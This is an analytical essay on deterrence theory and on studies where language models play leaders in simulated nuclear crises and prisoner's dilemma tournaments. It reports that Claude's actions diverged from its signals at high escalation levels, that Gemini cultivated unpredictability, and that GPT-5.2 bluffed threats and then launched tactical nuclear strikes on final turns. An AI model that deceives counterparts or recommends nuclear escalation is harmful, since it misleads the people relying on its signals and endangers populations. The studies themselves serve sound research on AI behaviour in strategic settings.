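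### Safer crises and more provocations

Making nuclear war less likely can make smaller conflicts more likely. Glenn Snyder set out this idea, the *stability–instability paradox*, in 1961. If two nuclear powers know that neither could win an all-out war, each may expect the other to avoid one and so feel freer to start a limited conflict.

A reliable machine could have the same effect. Suppose an adversary gains 5 from each provocation and would lose 1,000 in a war. If every provocation carries a 1% chance of war, its expected loss is 10, more than it gains, so it does not provoke. If the machine reduces the chance to 0.1%, the expected loss is only 1, and the adversary starts provoking. Ten provocations a year would carry about a 1% chance of war, in addition to the losses from the provocations themselves. The political scientist Robert Jervis similarly argued that better brakes would not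 make a game of chicken safer, because the drivers would go faster.

Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*, contrasts two explanations of the paradox. In the *red-line model*, states start small conflicts because they are confident that fear of nuclear war will keep the conflicts small. In the *brinkmanship model*, states start them in the hope that the risk of the fighting getting out of control will frighten the other side into concessions. Johnson favours the brinkmanship model and thinks any upper limit on the violence is an illusion.

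Johnson illustrates the danger with a fictional war in 2030. A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel at 6.30 in the morning. An American AI system interprets China's next moves as a threat and recommends a show of force. A Chinese system then warns of an American attack and recommends striking first. By 7.55 the American system is recommending a limited nuclear response. Afterwards the designers cannot fully explain either system's reasoning.

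The story shows how such a war could happen, but not how likely one is. Evidence on the paradox is also limited. Johnson notes that most case studies cover either the United States and the Soviet Union or India and Pakistan, and that nuclear powers have never fought a war using AI. His fictional systems are fast and opaque, and each misinterprets the other side's precautions. Slower machines that both governments understood might have avoided the war.

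A predictable machine might still make an adversary too confident. Johnson cites Alexander George and Richard Smoke, who found that deterrence often fails because the aggressor believes it can control the risks. An adversary that had run thousands of simulations that ended peacefully might believe this more firmly than one facing an unpredictable president, and forget that its own captains can make mistakes.

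Small, reliable penalties can make small provocations unprofitable, so the owner can discourage them without bringing back the danger of nuclear war. The paradox is most troubling when the machine has no response between doing nothing and starting a war.

### Fearful and greedy adversaries

Whether predictability calms a crisis depends partly on why the adversary might attack. In *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, Baliga and Sjöström (2009) distinguish conflicts in which aggression provokes more aggression from those in which it makes the other side back down. They quote the American political scientist Joseph Nye, who says people often see the First World War as an unwanted spiral of hostility and the Second as a failure to deter Hitler. A machine that predictably held back would reassure an adversary who might attack out of fear, but it would tempt one who might attack for gain.

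The owner often cannot tell which kind of adversary it faces, so it needs a rule that works for both. The machine could refrain from attacking unless attacked, and then reliably take back more than the attacker gained. In the surprise-attack example, one adversary in eight would attack a peaceful machine to gain 1. If the machine would respond by taking 2 from the attacker, that adversary would not attack either.

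A machine that decides afresh at each moment may have nothing to gain by responding to an attack, so it may follow only the half of this rule that reassures its adversary. Its predictability then encourages the adversary to apply pressure, because the adversary knows it will be safe however it behaves.

The machine also has to punish the right party. Suppose one of two rivals cuts an undersea cable, and the machine always retaliates but hits the innocent rival 30% of the time. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) shows that uncertainty about who attacked can spread aggression. When one possible attacker becomes more aggressive, it draws more suspicion, so the others can attack with less fear of blame.

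A predictable machine can reassure an adversary more easily when it defends the status quo than when it demands a change. Pauly points out that a side making a deterrent threat can usually keep its promise of restraint by continuing to do nothing. But a machine that has imposed a blockade to force a concession has to lift it once the adversary concedes, and the adversary has to believe that the machine's owner will allow this.

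## What language models did in simulated crises

Researchers cannot yet watch a machine manage a real crisis, but they can have language models play the leaders of rival states. A language model differs somewhat from the calculating machine in the earlier examples, because nobody writes down how much weight it gives to territory or lives, and it may hold back or strike because of habits it acquired in training. But its rivals in a simulated crisis, like the calculating machine's adversary, must still work out what it will do and how far they can push it.

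The first studies of this kind mainly tested whether models escalate. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) summarises a wargame by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in which all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases using nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Payne's study of February 2026 bears more directly on coercion, because each model had to judge its rival over many turns and could exploit what it learned.

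### The rules of Payne's game

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. State Alpha had the stronger nuclear forces and a cautious president who worried about his image. State Beta had the larger army and a premier described in the briefing as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic.

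Every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, signaled what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time and saw each other's signals and actions only afterwards. They chose from 30 options that ran from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a score that the models could not see. Surrender scored −95, a full-scale conventional assault 80, an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration 125, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target 450, and all-out nuclear war 1,000.

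The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, and it gained more if the gap between the two sides' actions was wide. A lead of 5 points won the game outright. Nine games had only a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at the deadline won.

Payne also built accidents into the simulation. When a model chose any option scoring 125 or more, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an option one to three steps more extreme. The simulation told only that model that the change was unintended.

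The table leaves out the three games in which a model played itself. The last column shows how often a model's action came within 50 points of its signal, over all 21 games.

| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Acted as it signalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 72% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 50% |

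### GPT-5.2 without a deadline

GPT-5.2 lost all four of the no-deadline games it played against the other models. Its average action scored 78, close to the score of a full-scale conventional assault, so it was restrained only compared with Claude (187) and Gemini (183).

GPT-5.2's rivals escalated further than it would, and it often understood what they were doing. In one game it wrote that Claude was probably "interpreting restraint as weakness", but it remained restrained. Payne concludes that GPT-5.2 had earned credibility for passivity, "and it was bullied accordingly". In a method resembling salami tactics, a rival could gain territory each turn by staying somewhat above the level GPT-5.2 was willing to match, without having to win an all-out war.

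Payne attributes the defeats to a reputation for reliable restraint, but his ratings support this less clearly than they first appear to. Over all 21 games, rivals judged GPT-5.2's resolve "highly credible" 51% of the time, compared with 46% for Claude and 26% for Gemini. But GPT-5.2 scored 43% in games without a deadline, slightly below Claude's 46%, and 67% in games with a deadline, most of which it won.

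GPT-5.2 also made far more threats than it carried out. Payne counted 241 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that" from GPT-5.2 and 34 from Claude. In one game that GPT-5.2 lost, Claude noted that GPT-5.2 had "bluffed on nuclear posturing twice". Rivals learned to expect restraint partly because they had seen GPT-5.2 fail to carry out its threats. An owner could correct this without making the machine harder to predict, by having it threaten less or carry out more of its threats.

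The same restraint did little harm when GPT-5.2 played itself. Neither side went beyond saying that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The game ran for all 40 turns, and the sides finished only 0.48 points apart. When two copies of Claude played, one won in seven turns after threatening the other's cities, although each copy considered the other highly credible.

### GPT-5.2 with a deadline

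In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six out of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight. Its most extreme action scored 900 in the median game with a deadline, compared with 175 in the median game without one.

In one of these games, GPT-5.2 and Claude were competing for rare mineral deposits, all of which would go to whichever held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. Claude noted that GPT-5.2's actions had matched its signals for five turns in a row, always with conventional operations, and forecast more of the same. GPT-5.2 reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", launched a tactical nuclear strike and won. In another game, Claude was 3.98 points ahead on the second-to-last turn and reasoned that GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat might mean its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities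 and won outright.

Gemini made a similar mistake in a game about the survival of the two regimes. On turn 19 of 20, it predicted that GPT-5.2 would avoid nuclear weapons and mobilise for conventional war. GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes (725), "strictly limited to military targets". The accident mechanism turned these into an all-out strike on Gemini's capital and population centres. GPT-5.2's only other all-out strike was also accidental, after it had chosen a final nuclear warning (950). Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose all-out war.

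The rivals had studied GPT-5.2's record, but it did not show what GPT-5.2 would do when it was losing and had no turns left. An adversary with a copy of the model could have found out by starting the simulation on the final turn. The change also makes sense for a decision-maker that weighs consequences, because holding back leaves a chance of recovering later only while more turns remain. Anyone who understood this reasoning might have found GPT-5.2 quite predictable, but relying only on its past behaviour may have been dangerous. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) concludes that testing a model in a single scenario may not be enough.

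### Claude's deception and Gemini's unpredictability

Claude used its reputation more skilfully. When its actions scored below 200, they matched its signals 84% of the time. Its actions went beyond its signals 70% of the time when they scored between 200 and 500, and 60% of the time above 500. Rivals could see the last five turns of signals and actions, and received reminders of major betrayals for longer, but they did not adapt. Claude never chose all-out nuclear war, and no rival found a way to exploit that limit in a game without a deadline.

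Without a deadline, Claude won every game against another model and GPT-5.2 lost every one. The two were about equally likely to do what they had signalled, so follow-through cannot explain the difference. They differed mainly in how far they would escalate when a rival pushed them. GPT-5.2 described its aim in one game as reversing its territorial losses while avoiding a slide into nuclear use, whereas Claude accepted a high risk of escalation to win. Of the four properties that the bullying argument conflates, the one that weakened GPT-5.2 without a deadline was its tendency to give ground, which came from what it valued.

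Payne suspects that this tendency came from training in which human raters reward a model for answers they find helpful and harmless, though he cannot confirm this from outside OpenAI. If he is right, a developer trying to make an AI military adviser safe could also make it easier to coerce, and might not notice until a rival took advantage.

Gemini followed something like the madman theory. It called its reputation for unpredictability "a tool, not just a trait", and its actions matched its signals only half the time. It won 4 of 12 games. Rivals dismissed its signals as not credible 21% of the time, compared with 8% for Claude and 9% for GPT-5.2. These results fit McManus's finding that human leaders seldom gain from a strong reputation for madness.

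Gemini's results are weak evidence against unpredictability, because it was also the worst forecaster of the three models and may have lost because it misread its rivals. Its predictions missed by 149 points on average, compared with 85 for Claude and 97 for GPT-5.2. Some of its madman talk also came from its role. The briefing for State Beta's premier praised his ability to keep adversaries guessing, and Claude also wrote about "my unpredictable reputation" when it played him. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. This suggests that the roles did not create the differences between models, though they may have shaped how the models explained themselves.

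### Why no model conceded

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. No model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, or in about 7% of choices.

Threats also seldom made rivals retreat. Payne found that opponents de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions. The rate was 27% after explicit conditional threats and lower after actual nuclear strikes, at 18% in the paper's main text and 14% in its appendix. Payne did not compare these rates with how often a model de-escalated after a mild action by its rival. Levels of violence rose and fell throughout the games, so some of the retreats might have happened anyway.

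The models never conceded in 21 simulated nuclear crises, though a machine that gives in whenever a threat outweighs the stakes should have done so at least once. This counts against the idea that any AI in a military role would be meek. It is weaker evidence about how a calculating machine would play chicken, because Payne's game did not punish both sides for refusing to yield in the same way. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but only territory decided the winner, and mutual destruction ended the game only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. A model kept its territory by matching its rival's escalation and lost some by conceding, so refusing to back down was often the better choice.

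The scenarios also discouraged backing down. In one, the leader was warned that allies would defect if it backed down. In another, both leaders were told that failing to act first meant "certain destruction". But in *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a short article about the study, Payne says he also reminded the models how devastating nuclear war would be. A model that gave great weight to the fictional population therefore had some reason to concede, even though the score gave it none.

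A model also could not win by committing first, because its signals did not bind it and its rival saw them only after both had moved. The study therefore does not test the part of the bullying argument in which one side makes a binding commitment that the other sees before moving.

### How much the rules decided

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on LessWrong, criticises Payne's accident mechanism because it could only make actions more aggressive. The mechanism was triggered 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games, and produced two of the three all-out nuclear strikes. Both strikes ended the game, so neither model could explain or make amends. The post also notes that much press coverage said AI had used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, whereas even the most aggressive model chose a tactical nuclear strike or worse in at most 11% of its actions.

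Accidents cannot easily explain why GPT-5.2 lost the games that had no deadline, but the post's criticism that the game's design favored aggression might. The more aggressive side gained territory each turn, so a restrained model would tend to lose to an aggressive one, even one that ignored its record. Claude might have won this way. The models' written reasoning suggests that they did use GPT-5.2's record, but they could have escalated without it. A better test would hide the record from some rivals and see whether GPT-5.2 did better against them.

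The number of games is also small. A model with an even chance in each game would win at least 8 of 12, as Claude did, about one time in five. The evidence that deadlines changed GPT-5.2's results is somewhat stronger. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. If its six losses had fallen at random among those twelve games, they would have included all four games without a deadline only about 3% of the time. Comparing the models' total wins is also slightly unfair, because half of Claude's games against other models had no deadline, compared with only a third of the other models' games.

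The scenarios differed in their stories as well as their deadlines. In one deadline scenario, the briefing said that success required "decisive nuclear action", so a model that launched may have been following the briefing. The contest over minerals gives clearer evidence, because neither state's survival was at stake and GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in both of its games.

Other simulations with different rules have produced less dramatic wars. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay argues that Payne's King's College results offer limited insight into how real conflicts escalate. Keay gives models military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human wargames, then runs a possible war over Taiwan hundreds of times. Nuclear use tends to occur when one side is about to lose the conventional war, and it usually stays limited. The most common endings are stalemates, pauses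 and bargaining, whereas most of Payne's games ended in outright victory. Keay gives no figures in the article, so the size of the difference is unclear.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested single decisions. It gave 151 scenarios written by experts to eight models, including GPT-5.2, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Answers that recommended using them were rare. Gemini gave the highest share, at 1.9%.

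Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. An adversary therefore cannot assume that a model that gives way when advising one country will give way when advising another. Answers also varied between identical runs, with all five runs agreeing on only 43% of the escalation prompts.

### Testing the effect of a known ending

Payne could not separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the story around it. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, separated them with a much simpler game. In each period, two copies of a model choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. From best to worst, the outcomes for a player are attacking while the other does nothing, both doing nothing, both attacking, and being attacked while doing nothing. Every game could last at most ten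 periods, but in the basic version the players did not know how many there would be.

In the basic version, 65% of games ended in war. When Chupilkin told the players there would be exactly ten periods, all 80 games ended in war, 60 of them in the first period. Gemini and GPT-5 explicitly reasoned backwards from the last period, as in the chain-store paradox. That reasoning leads a territory's defender to give up every slice of it, but here it led the players to attack at once, because neither could expect peace to last until the end.

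GPT-5 was the most warlike of the four models in this study, with 96% of its games ending in war across all versions of the game, compared with 33% for Anthropic's Sonnet. But in Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and Claude was aggressive. The two studies used different model versions and different games, so an adversary should be wary of treating restraint as a fixed trait of a company's models.

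When the players could exchange messages, the share of games that ended in war fell to 43%. In some games, GPT-5 proposed that neither side should attack without announcing it one period ahead, which would have removed the fear of a surprise attack. The messages were not binding, and in another game GPT-5 used one to announce that it was attacking immediately. The lower rate of war still gives some support to the case for predictable responses, since messages let the players tell each other what to expect.

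### When cooperation becomes a weakness

The *prisoner's dilemma* is a simpler way to see when restraint can be exploited. Each of two players can cooperate or defect. In the standard version, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, but over many rounds a player can punish a defector by defecting in return.

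*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes seven tournaments of this game, in which language models made almost 32,000 decisions. Most of the tournaments had 24 players, including well-known simple programs such as *tit for tat*, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. After each phase, successful kinds of player gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them. The researchers also varied the chance that a match would end after each round.

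OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was highly cooperative throughout. When matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round, it cooperated 88% of the time and grew from two copies to three. It usually retaliated in those matches, cooperating only about 16% of the time on the move after a rival exploited it.

When each round had a 75% chance of ending the match, most matches lasted a single round, so players could rarely punish anyone. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cut its cooperation to 2% and grew to 16 of the 24 players. GPT-4o mini cooperated 96% of the time and had died out by the third phase. No other tournament eliminated a language model. The researchers ran each tournament only once, with small models that are now old. But the result makes sense, because cooperating left GPT-4o mini defenceless when there was no later round in which to retaliate, just as the calculating machine is defenceless when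 the adversary takes the last slice of territory.

Forgiveness did not always hurt a model's results either. Models from three companies competed in the last tournament, which had a 10% chance of ending. Claude 3 Haiku went back to cooperating 63% of the time after a rival exploited it, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini. Claude gained a copy in that tournament, while GPT-4o mini lost one.

Newer models vary even more widely. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 of them in 38 games. The share of cooperative choices in prisoner's dilemmas and similar games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus still seems hard to exploit, because it cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated but only 4.5% of the time after a defection. An opponent who knows this can predict its next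 move fairly well and has a good reason to cooperate.

Llama 3.3 70B was a better target for coercion. It cooperated 14% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 22% after its opponent had defected, so an opponent could get slightly more cooperation by defecting. GPT-5 Nano almost always defected, whatever its opponent did. An opponent could predict it very well but take almost nothing from it, though neither side would gain much from the relationship.

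Even Opus could be exploited in round ten, which the players knew was the last. It cooperated 57% of the time in that round, when its opponent could defect without being punished later. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until round nine and then never cooperated in round ten. An opponent that foresaw this could defect first, so Gemini's calculation about the last round might make earlier cooperation harder to sustain.

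A company's next model may behave differently from its last. Cooperation fell from 50% in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. In Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8% to 57% over several versions. Newer models have replaced all three that Payne tested, so his results show how models can behave but are a poor guide to which current model would give way.

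Affonso tested language models on two versions of the game of chicken, but the results do not establish how often the models give way. Twenty of the 25 models scored below 0.09 on an index of risk-taking, which may mean that they usually gave way. However, the index also includes two games about sending and interpreting information, so a low score could also come from those. The frontier models also played each combination of game and opponent only once.

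A bargaining game shows more clearly how much a player could lose by conceding predictably. In the *Nash demand game*, two players each name the share they want, and both get nothing if the shares add up to more than the whole. Anthropic's models asked for between 32% and 41%. An opponent that knew a model would ask for 41% could demand 59% and get it, as long as the model did not raise its own demand in later rounds. A model that always demanded half would be even easier to predict, and no opponent could get more than half from it.
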